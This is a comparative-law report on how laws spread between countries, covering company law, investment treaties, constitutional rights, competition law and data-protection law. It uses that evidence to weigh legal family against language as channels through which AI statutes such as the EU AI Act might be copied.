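The survey reflects laws and books available in the summer of 2006. It also excludes borrowing between source countries, so it cannot show whether Germany copies from France more readily than from the United States. Spamann chose company law because it was his own field, and he says copying may be more common there than elsewhere. He also thought better communications and closer economic ties might replace legal-family models with global ones this century.

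A larger problem is that legislators can copy a law's wording without copying its policy. They can choose a policy on their own and use foreign wording to save time or to make the policy look respectable. They can also adopt another country's policy without copying its wording. Spamann argues that copying probably did affect policy, because the receiving countries often differed so much from the countries they copied. Malaysia and Singapore had authoritarian governments and companies with a few dominant shareholders, yet they copied laws from Britain and Australia, which had neither. He claims only that Ghana's law became more like England's than Senegal's did, not that copying made the laws work in the same way.

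He admits that the copying does not rule out the structural theory either, because governments that already share an attitude to markets might borrow wording only for convenience. Dates could help separate the theories, but the available ones are unreliable. One dataset put insider-trading laws in Malaysia and Singapore in 1973, before Britain's in 1980 and Australia's in 1991, which would mean that the supposed copies came before the originals. Spamann traced the 1973 rule to an earlier Australian provision that the dataset had not counted. Cross-country statistics depend on coding decisions like this one, so they need checking against the documents.

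### Japan's law from Illinois

Japan's experience shows how little legal family can matter when outsiders do the drafting. Its Commercial Code of 1899 followed mainly German models. During the American occupation, the *Law for Partial Amendment of Commercial Code* (1950) rewrote much of the code's company law, with new sections on the board of directors and the issuing of shares. The new rules followed the Illinois Business Corporation Act of 1933. According to *The significance and impact of the 1950 Amendments of the Commercial Code* (Takakura, 2001), these amendments strengthened shareholders' rights more than any earlier revision.

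Spamann reports that Japan's reform followed Illinois law only because the American officials in charge happened to be Illinois lawyers. He takes this from a 1953 article co-written by Thomas Blakemore, an American lawyer who had taken part in the occupation. Blakemore thought the reform unnecessary and imposed, so he may have been inclined to stress how arbitrary the choice was. Even so, the story fits Spamann's argument in one respect, because the officials used the law they knew, as lawyers in Nairobi or Dakar did. The difference is that the model depended on the officials' background rather than Japan's.

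Japan's company law drifted away from the Illinois statute it was based on. McGinty (2018), in *Legal Families and the Birth, Growth and Death of a Corporate Law*, and West (2001), in *The Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law*, both tracked Japanese rules over many decades. West compared Japan's law with Illinois law and an American model act that was also based on the Illinois statute. Using nearly 30,000 observations from 1950 to 2000, he found that the laws had grown apart despite close contact between the two countries. He thinks Japan usually changed its law after a scandal, foreign pressure or international competition, while American states had additional reasons, such as competing with each other to attract companies.

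### One rule in Japan and Ontario

McGinty looked at one rule, that shareholders must approve directors' pay. English company law had this rule by 1862. Ontario's first company law, of 1874, did not, and the province adopted a version only in 1897. Japan put a similar rule in its code of 1899, although the German code of 1897 had a different one. So Japan, whose law was mainly German, had an English-style rule, while Ontario, a common-law province, went without one for more than twenty years.

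The courts in both places then had to decide whether the rule covered a director's wages for ordinary work, such as a mechanic's job in the company's workshop. An Ontario judge said in 1894 that it did not. Another judge rejected that view in 1902 because it would let directors evade the rule by giving themselves another title. By about 1919 the courts had settled on the 1894 view, so long as the pay was reasonable for the work. Japan's Supreme Court reached much the same result in a single short judgment in 1985, holding that the rule did not cover such wages if the company had a clear pay system. Courts in different legal families gave similar answers because they faced the same problem, which is a reason not to treat every similarity as borrowing.

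In 1982 Ontario dropped the rule that shareholders vote on directors' pay, while Japan has kept it for most companies. This runs against the claim that common-law countries protect shareholders better. McGinty attributes the difference to Canada's federal system. Parliament passed a new federal company law in 1975, and within a decade nine of the ten provinces had rewritten their own laws to match. The federal law let directors set their own pay, so Ontario's shareholders lost their vote as a minor part of a much larger reform.

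This counts against the structural theory but hardly weakens the copying theory, since Ontario was following another common-law legislature. Japan's adoption of the rule is harder to explain by copying within legal families. But McGinty infers the English source from the similar wording and does not cite a record of what the drafters read. He also warns that his comparison covers one rule in two places and may not be typical.

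Cabrelli and Siems (2015), in *Convergence, Legal Origins, and Transplants in Comparative Corporate Law*, covered a broader set of problems by asking experts to solve ten hypothetical company-law disputes under the laws of ten countries. They found some evidence of transplants and concluded that legal origins have "only limited value" in explaining company law today. This conflicts with Spamann less than it seems to, because they studied the United States, Japan and eight European states then in the EU. Several were source countries, and none appeared in his main sample. Legal family may well matter more in Kenya or Senegal than in Germany or Finland.

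### Which channels could work for AI law

Foreign legal aid could probably spread AI rules today, because advisers still tend to recommend the law they know. But French, German and Dutch advisers now have the same AI statute at home, the EU AI Act, so their agencies would no longer promote different national models in different parts of the world, although they might still work mostly in civil-law and Eastern European countries. Britain left the EU before the Act passed, so British advisers would not be recommending their own law if they recommended the Act.

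Organizations that write laws for a group of countries could have a larger effect. The Commonwealth Secretariat could offer its members a model AI statute even if Britain had nothing suitable to copy. OHADA's members could adopt a uniform act, which would put the same rules in place across most of French-speaking Africa. Because OHADA deals with business law, rules on AI products or commercial uses would suit it better than frontier-risk provisions, which mainly concern public safety.

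Student migration is likely to work more slowly. Most senior lawyers now drafting AI statutes finished their studies before any country had a general AI law. Those who studied abroad may have brought home contacts and a habit of consulting one foreign country's law, but not knowledge of its AI rules. Case law is also less help than it was in company law. Commonwealth drafters had good reason to keep British wording when decades of English decisions explained it. The AI Act has no comparable body of decisions, and its high-risk rules do not apply yet.

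Chance could matter a great deal for frontier-risk provisions, because so few lawyers have drafted one. A government that wants such a provision may have to rely on one or two outside experts, as Japan relied on the lawyers from Illinois. The text could then depend more on where those experts have worked than on the country's legal family.

The method used to trace the British shareholder rule could also help trace AI laws. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate chapter on general-purpose models; legislators added one during the negotiations. Drafters elsewhere could therefore have copied the entire 2021 text and still have no frontier-risk provisions.

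## Statistical tests on investment, financial and constitutional rules

Statistical studies can estimate how much a shared legal family or language raises the odds that one country copies another's law, because they include countries that had the same ties and copied nothing. Documents can establish individual cases, such as Kenya's copying of British company law, but not those odds. None of the studies below concerns AI, and few measure legal family and language side by side. But investment treaties, constitutional rights and competition laws have each spread to more than a hundred countries, which gives researchers enough cases to compare.

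### How a diffusion test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know why some countries adopted an AI law sooner than others. She lists every country in every year since the first law and marks which ones had adopted it. The hazard is the chance that a country still without the law adopts it in a given year. A hazard model estimates how that chance depends on the country's circumstances, including what other countries have already done. A version with both channels looks like this:

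h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a·F + b·L + c·X)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that can vary by year but is the same for every country. F is the share of the other countries in the legal family that had adopted by the end of the previous year, and L is the same share for countries with the same language. X stands for controls such as income, trade with the EU and the presence of AI companies. The researcher estimates a and b, the strengths of the two channels.

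A hypothetical country has 20 other members in its legal family, 6 of which have adopted the law, and 4 language partners, 2 of which have adopted it, so F is 0.30 and L is 0.50. If a is 1.0 and b is 0.6 (invented values) and the controls add nothing, the country's hazard is exp(1.0 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50), or about 1.82, times the baseline. With a baseline of 2% a year, its chance of adopting the law is about 3.6% a year. Over ten years, that gives a 31% chance, compared with 18% if none of those countries had adopted it.

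If one more family member adopts, F rises to 0.35 and the hazard goes up by about 5%. If one more language partner adopts, L rises to 0.75 and the hazard goes up by about 16%. One more language partner therefore has about three times the effect of one more family member, although a is larger than b, because the language group is so small. Using the number of adopters instead of the share would assume that every adopter matters equally. Neither choice is obviously right, so a result that appears under only one of them deserves less trust.

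Researchers usually estimate a and b with a method named after the statistician David Cox, which compares each country that adopts with the countries that had not yet done so. Suppose three countries have not yet adopted. Ours has a multiplier of 1.82. Another has the same family share but no adopters among its language partners, so its multiplier is 1.35. The third has no adopters in either group, so its multiplier is 1. The three multipliers add up to 4.17, so the model gives our country a 1.82/4.17, or 44%, chance of being the next to adopt. The researcher picks the values of a and b that make the actual sequence of adoptions as likely as possible.

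The baseline cancels out of this calculation because it is the same multiplier for all three countries. A shock that reached every country, such as the arrival of chatbots, would therefore mostly count as baseline and not look like copying, but a shock that affected only one legal family would still look like copying.

The main difficulty is that F and L tend to rise together. If they were equal for every country, a·F + b·L would be the same as (a + b)·F. Estimates of 1.0 for a and 0.6 for b would then fit the data as well as 1.6 and 0, or 0 and 1.6. Real data are not that extreme, but the more closely the two shares move together, the less precise the estimates of a and b become.

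A hazard model can also help distinguish copying from the structural theory that legal families regulate differently because of inherited attitudes. Under that theory, belonging to the common-law family should change a country's hazard from the start, regardless of which other countries have adopted. Copying should make the hazard rise as other family members adopt. A good test therefore includes a fixed marker for legal family as well as F.

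These tests need many adoptions. A rough rule among statisticians is ten per variable, so a model with two channels and four controls would need about sixty.

### Investor protection

In the best-known statistical work on legal families, La Porta and colleagues compared countries' rules in the 1990s. They did not examine who had adopted the rules first, so their results do not test diffusion. They scored shareholder protection in 49 countries on eight points, including whether shareholders could vote by mail and whether minority shareholders had a remedy against oppression. As Siems summarizes the results, common-law countries protected shareholders and creditors better than civil-law countries did, especially those in the French branch. Related studies found that French civil-law countries regulated new businesses more heavily (in a sample of 85 countries) and had more formal court proceedings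 (in a sample of 109).

Spamann rechecked the shareholder scores against the underlying law in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010) and corrected them for 33 of 46 countries. The correlation between the original and corrected scores was only 0.53, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The corrected scores no longer showed that common-law countries protected shareholders better.

Siems (2007), in *Shareholder Protection Around the World ("Leximetric II")*, built a new index of ten rules and applied it to 20 countries for each year from 1995 to 2005. Rich countries mostly scored higher than poor ones, but scores did not divide clearly by legal family. In 1995 Canada was among the top three countries and Pakistan among the bottom three, though both are common-law countries.

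Total scores can hide differences. In 2005 the United States and France both scored 7.25 out of 10, but for different rules. Siems therefore also compared countries rule by rule. He found that laws were relatively similar among the common-law countries, but not within the French or German families. This fits Spamann's evidence that Commonwealth drafters copied each other, though here too a shared language could explain the pattern.

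Siems thinks the main question for a country that copied its company law is what happened afterward. Two countries that copied the same source can end up with different laws because they copied different versions, or because one kept up with changes in the source country and the other did not. A study that records only each country's legal family would not capture these differences.

Legal family also correlates with things it could hardly cause. Siems cites a tongue-in-cheek paper by West that found a statistically significant link between French legal origin and success in the football World Cup. West suggested that the Napoleonic Code might improve teams by taking discretion away from their coaches.

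### Legal family or colonial power

Colonial rule is the more serious alternative explanation. Britain brought its colonies the common law, but it also brought schools, hospitals and a style of local government, and it chose which territories to take. In *Legal Origin or Colonial History?*, Klerman, Mahoney, Spamann et al. (2011) tried to separate the effect of the law from these other influences.

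One study looked mainly at economic growth per person from 1960 to 2007. Common-law countries grew by an average of 2.01% a year and French civil-law countries by 1.53%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap was much larger when countries were grouped by colonial ruler instead, with former British colonies growing by 2.30% a year and former French colonies by 0.95%.

Two groups of countries help to test whether legal systems explain the differences in growth among former colonies. Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands and Belgium also gave their colonies French-style civil law, so if the law were what mattered, those colonies should have grown about as slowly as France's. Instead, their growth was statistically indistinguishable from that of former British colonies. The second group, former British colonies with mixed legal systems such as Sri Lanka and Botswana, had less common law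 than other British colonies but grew at least as fast.

Klerman and colleagues then looked for what the colonial rulers had done differently. In 1960, former French colonies averaged 0.51 primary-school pupils per school-age child and had a life expectancy of about 46 years, compared with 0.74 pupils and about 54 years in former British colonies. These two measures accounted for all the differences in growth between the groups. Measures of the legal system itself, such as judicial independence and the use of precedent, had no visible effect. Results for other outcomes, including corruption, stock market size and the length of court cases, were mixed and mostly not statistically significant.

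This evidence is about growth. According to the study, data of this kind cannot test Spamann's copying theory, and Britain may have taken places with better prospects. The study does show that an apparent effect of legal family could easily be an effect of colonial history, because Britain was the only European power that left common law in its colonies.

*Colonial Experiences and Contemporary Laws* (Chang, Chilton and colleagues, 2024) addresses the question more directly by comparing the content of countries' present-day laws. Countries with a shared colonial past have more similar laws than countries without one, and this effect is about twice as large as that of a shared legal origin. This suggests that any estimate of how legal family affects the spread of AI rules should control for the former colonial power.

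### Investment treaties

A bilateral investment treaty is an agreement in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors, usually with a right to take disputes to international arbitration. In practice the poorer country gives up more, because it hosts the investment and agrees to let foreign arbitrators review its decisions. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons (2006), in *Diffusion of Bilateral Investment Treaties*, used a Cox model to study why so many governments signed. Their data covered 6,781 pairs of countries and 1,125 treaties from 1958 to the start of 2000.

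They tested whether a host country was more likely to sign when similar countries already had treaties. For each host, they averaged the number of treaties in force among the other hosts in the previous year, giving more weight to more similar countries. To measure economic competition, they weighted each rival by how closely its exports, or its workforce and infrastructure, resembled the host's. To measure imitation of cultural peers, they gave countries with the same main language a weight of one and the rest zero, and did the same for religion and for former colonial ruler. The share F in the worked example is the simplest version of this average.

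Competition had a clear effect. A country's rate of signing rose by 11% for each additional treaty that countries with similar exports had signed on average. This compounds, so a country whose closest competitors averaged 15 treaties would sign at almost five times the rate of one whose competitors had none. By the late 1990s, the difference in the probability of having signed was almost 20 percentage points.

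The estimated effects of the cultural measures were close to zero. An additional treaty among countries with the same language is estimated to raise the rate by 1%, and one among countries with the same former ruler to lower it by 1%. But the margin of error for language runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 13%, so the true effect could be as large as that of competitors with similar exports. The estimate for religion is much more precise and rules out a large effect.

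Pairs of countries that shared a language signed treaties with each other at a rate 57% higher than other pairs, while a colonial tie cut the rate by more than half. One suggested explanation is that investors may already have trusted the legal systems of former colonies. A common language seems to have helped two governments reach a deal, but there is no sign that it led governments to imitate each other.

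Common-law host countries signed investment treaties at about two-thirds the rate of other hosts. Elkins and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that investors already trusted common-law courts, but they also note that common-law countries tend to avoid treaties in general. They included legal family only as a fixed trait of each host and did not test whether hosts followed others in their family.

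The study is also biased toward finding diffusion. If peers resemble each other in ways the controls do not capture, the model attributes some of that resemblance to influence. The study acknowledges that its estimates may be slightly too high for this reason.

The finding on competition may not apply to AI rules. A government that signs an investment treaty can hope to draw investment away from a rival that has not. A government with no frontier developers gains no such advantage from a frontier-risk provision, and one that wants to attract developers may see the provision as a drawback.

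### Constitutional rights

Constitutions are a harder test for diffusion because people tend to see them as expressions of national character. In *Words of Liberty*, Versteeg (2010) coded 729 constitutional documents from 188 countries, covering 1946 to 2006, for 237 features such as individual rights and judicial review. She found that local needs and values explained little of the content. The best predictor of whether a country adopted a provision was whether other countries had already done so.

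Versteeg and Benedikt Goderis then modeled the adoption of 108 constitutional rights to find which countries others followed, using averages like those in the treaty study. Countries tended to follow the earlier choices of their former colonial ruler, and of countries that shared their legal origin, religion, former ruler or main aid donor. A common language was not among the ties that predicted adoption. The effects were strongest when a country wrote its first constitution.

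This is the best statistical support for a legal-family channel, because legal family still mattered when the model accounted separately for colonial ties. It also weakens the case for language, although a weak effect may be hard to detect when so many language partners are also former colonies of the same country. The finding on first constitutions is relevant because most countries have not yet passed their first general AI law, and drafters with no existing text to amend may be especially open to foreign models. But a government can add a right to a constitution without creating an agency or hiring anyone, and then ignore it. An AI law that requires inspections costs more to adopt, so governments may be slower to copy one just because their peers have.

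### Whether voters notice foreign models

The studies so far treat governments as the ones who choose a model. Katerina Linos, a legal scholar at Berkeley, tested whether foreign models also influence voters. *Diffusion through Democracy* (2011) reports survey experiments on family policy in which American respondents learned what the United Nations recommended or what other countries had done. Many changed their views, although Americans have a reputation for ignoring foreign examples.

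Linos also found that voters hear mostly about large and nearby countries. Among the rich countries in the OECD, governments were more likely to imitate the countries whose news their citizens followed. A shared language can therefore also spread policy through the news, since people mostly follow foreign news in their own language. A New Zealand voter probably hears more about a British AI law than about a Korean one. But family benefits are easier to judge than rules for AI developers, so it is not clear that the effect would be as strong for frontier-risk provisions.

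### Competition law

Competition (antitrust) law may be the closest precedent for AI because it is also regulatory law with two rival models. The United States passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and the EU's founding treaty followed in 1957. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts fewer than 30 countries with competition laws in the 1980s and more than 130 today (ITIF 2026).

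Bradford, Chilton, Linos and colleagues (2019), in *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, compared the competition laws of 126 countries up to 2010. They coded each country's statutes on 36 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law bans price fixing or allows prison sentences. They calculated how closely each set of answers matched those for the EU and the United States, on a scale from −1 (opposite on every question) to 1 (identical).

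In 2010, countries outside the EU scored on average 0.32 for similarity to EU law and 0.17 for similarity to American law. Seventy-one countries were closer to the EU and 22 to the United States. The pattern remained when the American side of the comparison included major American court decisions, and when the comparison covered only ten core questions.

They also checked for copied wording by having two reviewers read each law for nine distinctive phrases, three American and six European. By 2010, 51% of non-EU countries with a competition law had used at least one of the European phrases and none of the American ones, and 10% had done the reverse. The longer European list made a match with EU law more likely, but the most common European phrase still appeared in the laws of 48 countries, compared with 25 for the most common American one, "substantially lessen competition."

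Legal family explains only part of which model countries chose. Australia, Canada and New Zealand stayed closer to the American model in content and wording. India and South Africa, which La Porta and colleagues also class as common-law countries, were closer to the EU. Japan, in the German family, was closer to the United States. Bradford and colleagues did not test family or language in a regression, so their study shows that rules often crossed families but not how much family slowed their spread. They found that population, income and level of democracy were poor predictors of which model a country chose, which makes it less likely that similar countries reached similar rules independently.

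One proposed explanation is trade. Of 88 trade agreements the EU had signed with other countries, 64 required the parties to have or adopt a competition law. Turkey had no competition law before it negotiated a customs union with the EU in 1995, and it then adopted one with a similarity score of 0.46.

Another explanation is that EU competition law is easier for inexperienced drafters and officials to use because it sets out its rules in more detail. This is partly because it draws on the civil-law tradition of EU members. The Sherman Act is short and leaves the details to courts, so a country that copies it gets little guidance unless its judges also study a century of American cases. If this explanation is right, the source country's legal family affects how far its law spreads, even among countries outside that family. The AI Act is also detailed, but drafters may find it harder to copy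 as a whole because it runs to 113 articles, while the copied phrases in competition law came from a few short provisions.

Language and colonial ties also affected how EU rules spread. Ecuador copied Spain's competition law almost word for word, and because Spain had based its law on the EU's, Ecuador ended up with EU rules. Hong Kong and Singapore got EU rules by copying British law. A data set that recorded only the final similarity to EU law would not show these routes, so the rules would seem to have spread regardless of language or legal family.

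This route may be narrower for AI. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so Spain does not need to rewrite it, and Ecuadorian drafters will not find a Spanish version already cut down for a single country. They can still borrow from the national laws that set up regulators and fines. For English-speaking common-law countries, Ireland has replaced Britain as the obvious source of adapted EU rules.

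### Places where family and language part

In a few places, family and language point to different source countries, though these places are less tidy than they look.

| Place | Legal ancestry | Main languages of the law | What borrowing could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rwanda** | Belgian civil law | Kinyarwanda, English, French | Use of English-language models would favor language over family |
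| **Cameroon** | French civil law in most regions, English common law in two | French, English | Differences between lawyers in the two parts of one country |
| **Mauritius** | French private law, English public law | English, with some codes in French | French rules on liability alongside British rules on regulators would favor family |
| **South Africa** | Roman-Dutch private law, English public law | English | Dutch or Belgian liability rules would favor family |
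| **Philippines** | Spanish private law, American public law | English | Spanish liability rules would favor family |
| **Quebec** | French private law, English public law | French, English | French models would favor family or language over trade with the United States |

Rwanda is probably the most useful case. It has a civil-law background from Belgian rule, but its schools have taught in English since 2008 and it joined the Commonwealth in 2009. Neighboring Burundi was also under Belgian rule and still uses French for most government business. If the two countries' new laws began to draw on different sources after 2008, language would be a plausible reason. But Rwanda switched to English partly because of its quarrel with France, which could also have turned its drafters away from French law.

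Cameroon has both legal traditions under one national government. A national AI law would apply in both, and its text would mostly reflect the French-speaking majority that dominates the ministries. Cameroon also belongs to OHADA, the organization for uniform business law, whose founding treaty originally made French the only working language. Lawyers in the English-speaking regions objected to applying OHADA's acts, in a dispute over both language and legal tradition.

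Language, the most recent colonial ruler and the public-law tradition all tie the Philippines, South Africa and Mauritius to Britain or the United States, so any of the three could explain British or American rules for an AI regulator there. Legal family could predict a different source only for the parts of an AI law that deal with compensation or contracts. Quebec's private law and language both tie it to France, so evidence from the province cannot separate their effects, but it can help to show whether the two together outweigh a large neighbor's influence.

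Standard data sets discard much of this information by giving each country a single label. Klerman and colleagues assign Cameroon to France because the French part had more people. They treat the Philippines as a former American colony, although Spain ruled it for more than three centuries, and count Quebec as part of common-law Canada. They class Mauritius as mixed, and criticize an earlier study that put it in the French civil-law group. Klerman and colleagues found only 11 former British colonies with mixed systems, and three of those had no growth data. With so few cases, changing one or two labels could change the result of a regression.

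## Data-protection laws: what comparing the texts shows

Data-protection laws govern how companies and public bodies collect, use and share information about people. More countries have such a law than have a competition law. Researchers have begun to compare the texts by computer, which is the most direct way to learn which foreign law a drafter worked from, but the method is much less reliable when the laws are in different languages.

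### How the laws spread

Sweden enacted the first national data-protection law in 1973. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has published regular counts of countries with such laws since 2011. His 2023 count of 162 was more than double the figure of a dozen years earlier, according to *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (Swift, 2023). *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) reports that the total had reached 172 by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted their first law since 1973, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. The total depends on what counts as a data-protection law. At about the same time, the International Association of Privacy Professionals listed only 144 countries, according to *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey).

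The EU's main data-protection texts are a 1995 directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in 2018. Much of the spread of such laws came before the GDPR. By 2012, 81 countries had a general data-protection law, according to *The European model* (Saliou, 2021), an article for the research lab of the French data-protection regulator, the CNIL. *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* (Swift, 2023) reports that more than 40 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America passed new laws in the GDPR's first five years.

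To check whether earlier laws had followed Europe, Greenleaf listed ten features found in the 1995 directive but not in two older international texts, one from the OECD and one from the Council of Europe. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), 19 of the 33 non-European laws he examined had at least seven of the ten, and 13 had at least nine. A law based only on the OECD's text would have had almost none of the ten features, so these matches point to the EU.

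The United States offered a different model, with separate laws for sectors such as health care and mostly voluntary commitments elsewhere. It promoted this approach through APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, but Saliou describes the European model as the clear winner. Canada, New Zealand and Singapore share English and the common law with the United States, yet they enacted general laws that draw more on European law. A shared legal family and language may still have helped spread the EU's rules. Britain had to write the 1995 directive into national law, and its Data Protection Act of 1998 gave other common-law countries an English-language version to copy.

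### What EU approval offers

An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there from the EU without further safeguards. According to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page, the Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states approve the decision before the Commission adopts it.

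The approved countries come from several legal families, including Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, as well as New Zealand, Britain and, for some companies only, Canada and the United States. According to Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, the Commission approved Brazil in January 2026 as part of a wider trade partnership, adding to 16 earlier decisions. Kenya may be next, and would be the first African country to have such an arrangement with the EU. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reports that Kenya's data commissioner and an EU commissioner welcomed the end of their negotiations in November 2026.

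Some governments clearly legislated with EU approval in mind, including Uruguay, which modeled its 2008 law on the directive in the hope of an adequacy decision and received one in 2012. But well over a hundred countries have data-protection laws without EU approval, so the prospect of approval cannot be the whole explanation. In *Follow the Leader?* (2022), Carrillo and Jackson compared reforms in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay. They knew of no Latin American country other than Argentina and Uruguay that had applied for EU approval by then. European countries are rarely among the region's main trading partners, and most legislators there said they followed the EU because its standards were the most modern and protective. This fits Bradford's market-based theory of the Brussels effect poorly, although politicians may prefer to cite high standards rather than commercial pressure.

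The EU can approve a country's data-protection law even if it doesn't copy the GDPR. According to Carrillo and Jackson, Brazil's law lets the regulator decide how quickly companies must report a data breach, while the GDPR sets a limit of 72 hours. It also bases fines on a company's revenue in Brazil instead of worldwide, and lets the regulator ask for an impact assessment where the GDPR requires one. Kanstinger (2026) reports in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* that the EU's data-protection board nevertheless stressed how closely Brazil's rules match the GDPR. The EU therefore influences what other countries' laws do more than how they are worded.

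The AI Act has no close equivalent of an adequacy decision. A Kenyan company that sells hiring software in Europe has to meet the Act's requirements whatever Kenyan law requires, so copying the Act into Kenyan law would not make it easier for the company to sell there. This is one reason to expect general AI laws to follow the EU less closely than data-protection laws did.

### How to measure the distance between two texts

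Text distance is a number from 0, for the same wording, to 1, for texts with nothing in common. The simplest version is the Jaccard distance, which compares the sets of different words in two texts:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Here X and Y are the sets of words, |X ∩ Y| is the number of words that appear in both, and |X ∪ Y| is the number that appear in at least one. Take two invented clauses:

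- **Clause A:** The controller shall notify the authority of a breach within 72 hours.
- **Clause B:** The controller shall notify the authority of a serious breach without delay.

Each clause has 11 distinct words, counting the repeated "the" once. The clauses share eight words: the, controller, shall, notify, authority, of, a and breach. Together they contain 11 + 11 − 8 = 14 distinct words, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 8/14, or about 0.43.

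Researchers can compare short sequences of words, called n-grams, instead of single words. The clauses each have 11 two-word sequences, such as "shall notify", and share seven of them, so the distance rises to 1 − 7/15, or about 0.53. Longer sequences are better evidence that a drafter copied whole phrases, because two drafters working separately will often choose the same words but seldom the same string of them.

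Cosine distance also takes into account how often each word appears:

Cosine distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

In this formula, A and B are lists of word counts. To get A · B, multiply the two counts for each word and add up the results. In the example, "the" contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and the other seven shared words contribute 1 each, which makes 11. The length |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts, here √14, and |B| is also √14. The cosine distance is 1 − 11/14, or about 0.21.

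Cosine distance is usually lower than Jaccard distance for laws because common words such as "the" and "shall" dominate the word counts, as do "data" and "processing" in data-protection laws. Scores on the two measures cannot be compared directly, and either is hard to interpret without known cases as reference points.

### Regional templates

In *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (2024), Edward McNicholas, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, and Christopher Crum, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared 148 data-protection laws. They also measured several pairs of older texts as benchmarks. The table shows their average for data-protection laws alongside these benchmarks.

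| Pair of texts | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948 | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| **Average pair of data-protection laws** | **0.752** | **0.386** |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| An article of Italy's 1988 code of criminal procedure and the US evidence rules that influenced it | 0.921 | 0.710 |
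| Unrelated US and German tax provisions | 0.926 | 0.795 |

Even though India's act is a known copy of the British original, the two share less than half of their combined vocabulary. The average pair of data-protection laws is about as similar as the first American copyright act and the British statute that influenced it. That is fairly close, given that the average includes laws from every continent. Ten bills of rights from countries with a shared legal origin were further apart, with a Jaccard distance of 0.840 and a cosine distance of 0.604.

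McNicholas and Crum counted two laws as near-copies if their texts had a Jaccard distance below 0.69 or a cosine distance below 0.2. Of the 10,878 possible pairs among the 148 laws, 14.06% (about 1,530) met the Jaccard threshold and only 1.39% (about 150) met the cosine threshold. Both measures are reasonable but their results differ tenfold, so neither figure should be reported alone. McNicholas and Crum also found that the laws have grown more alike over time, and that near-copies are more common now than at any earlier point.

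McNicholas and Crum find that countries' data-protection laws resemble those of their neighbors more than those of the EU. Governments have mostly adopted a simplified European template that circulates within their region, and fewer have copied the directive or the GDPR directly. Two clusters illustrate this, one of island states and one in southern Africa. Both took their main ideas from the EU but worded them differently.

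Data-protection laws differ in the reasons they accept for using personal data. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda both allow it for administering justice or exercising a function given by law. Zambia and Zimbabwe instead have a broader public-interest ground, which is closer to the GDPR. Britain's 1998 act contained grounds very like the two Caribbean ones, so the islands may have taken their wording from it. Barbados kept the older grounds even though it passed its law in 2019, after the GDPR had taken effect.

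These clusters are evidence against the idea that legal family or language alone decides which model a country follows, because the two groups should then look alike. Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Zambia and Zimbabwe all use English. The first three belong to the common-law family, while Zimbabwe's law has Roman-Dutch roots as well as common-law ones. Both channels could still operate within each group, because its members share a language and most of their legal ancestry.

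Some of the difference between the clusters' laws could come from when they were passed, since Antigua and Barbuda legislated in 2013, before the GDPR, and Zambia and Zimbabwe did so in 2021. The Caribbean states' 2008 trade agreement with the EU also required them to set up data-protection regimes. Laws in the same cluster can differ on important points too. Zambia requires an assessment before certain risky uses of data, such as systematic monitoring of a public area, but Zimbabwe does not.

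Direct evidence of a regional template comes from the Southern African Development Community (SADC). Boshe and Goberna Caride report in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order in Africa* that SADC's model law recommends a system of class actions. In line with that recommendation, Eswatini's 2022 act requires its regulator to create one. SADC's members include English-, French- and Portuguese-speaking countries, so its model law can spread across both legal families and languages.

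### Imitation or learning

McNicholas and Crum think that imitation drives many of the new laws, rather than learning from results abroad. Their evidence is indirect. The four most similar pairs of data-protection laws were on average 3.5 years apart, compared with more than eight years for gaming compacts, which are agreements on casinos between American states and Native American tribes. For the bills of rights, the gap was 28 or 38.5 years, depending on the measure.

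The second test is for "stasis periods", which appear to be stretches without new adoptions. These make up 13.5% of the record for data protection, compared with 75.7% for the gaming compacts and 52.0% for systems that classify hospital patients. If governments had waited to see results before acting, we would expect longer gaps between data-protection laws.

Neither test is strong. The first rests on four pairs out of more than ten thousand. A short gap between two copies does not show that the second government ignored results, because both could have learned from Europe's experience since 1995. If governments are imitating rather than learning, they might copy an AI law before anyone knows whether it works.

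### Regulators' networks

Data-protection regulators have formed networks that follow old colonial ties:

- **Ibero-American Data Protection Network (2003):** regulators from Spain, Portugal and Latin America.
- **Francophone Association of Personal Data Protection Authorities (2007):** regulators from French-speaking countries.
- **Common Thread Network (2013):** regulators from Commonwealth countries.

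Saliou argues that these bodies let former colonial powers pass on the European model, through methods ranging from staff training to help with drafting. The clearest case is Madagascar, where the French-speaking association revised the draft of the country's 2014 data-protection law and exchanged information with the justice ministry. Saliou wrote for the CNIL, which belongs to that association and has an interest in its success, but the claim about Madagascar is specific enough to check.

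The Ibero-American network issued standards in 2017 to help its members write similar laws. Boshe and Goberna Caride report that the standards name the GDPR as their benchmark, but they do not trace any particular statute to the standards. Saliou likewise gives no example of a draft that passed through the Commonwealth network.

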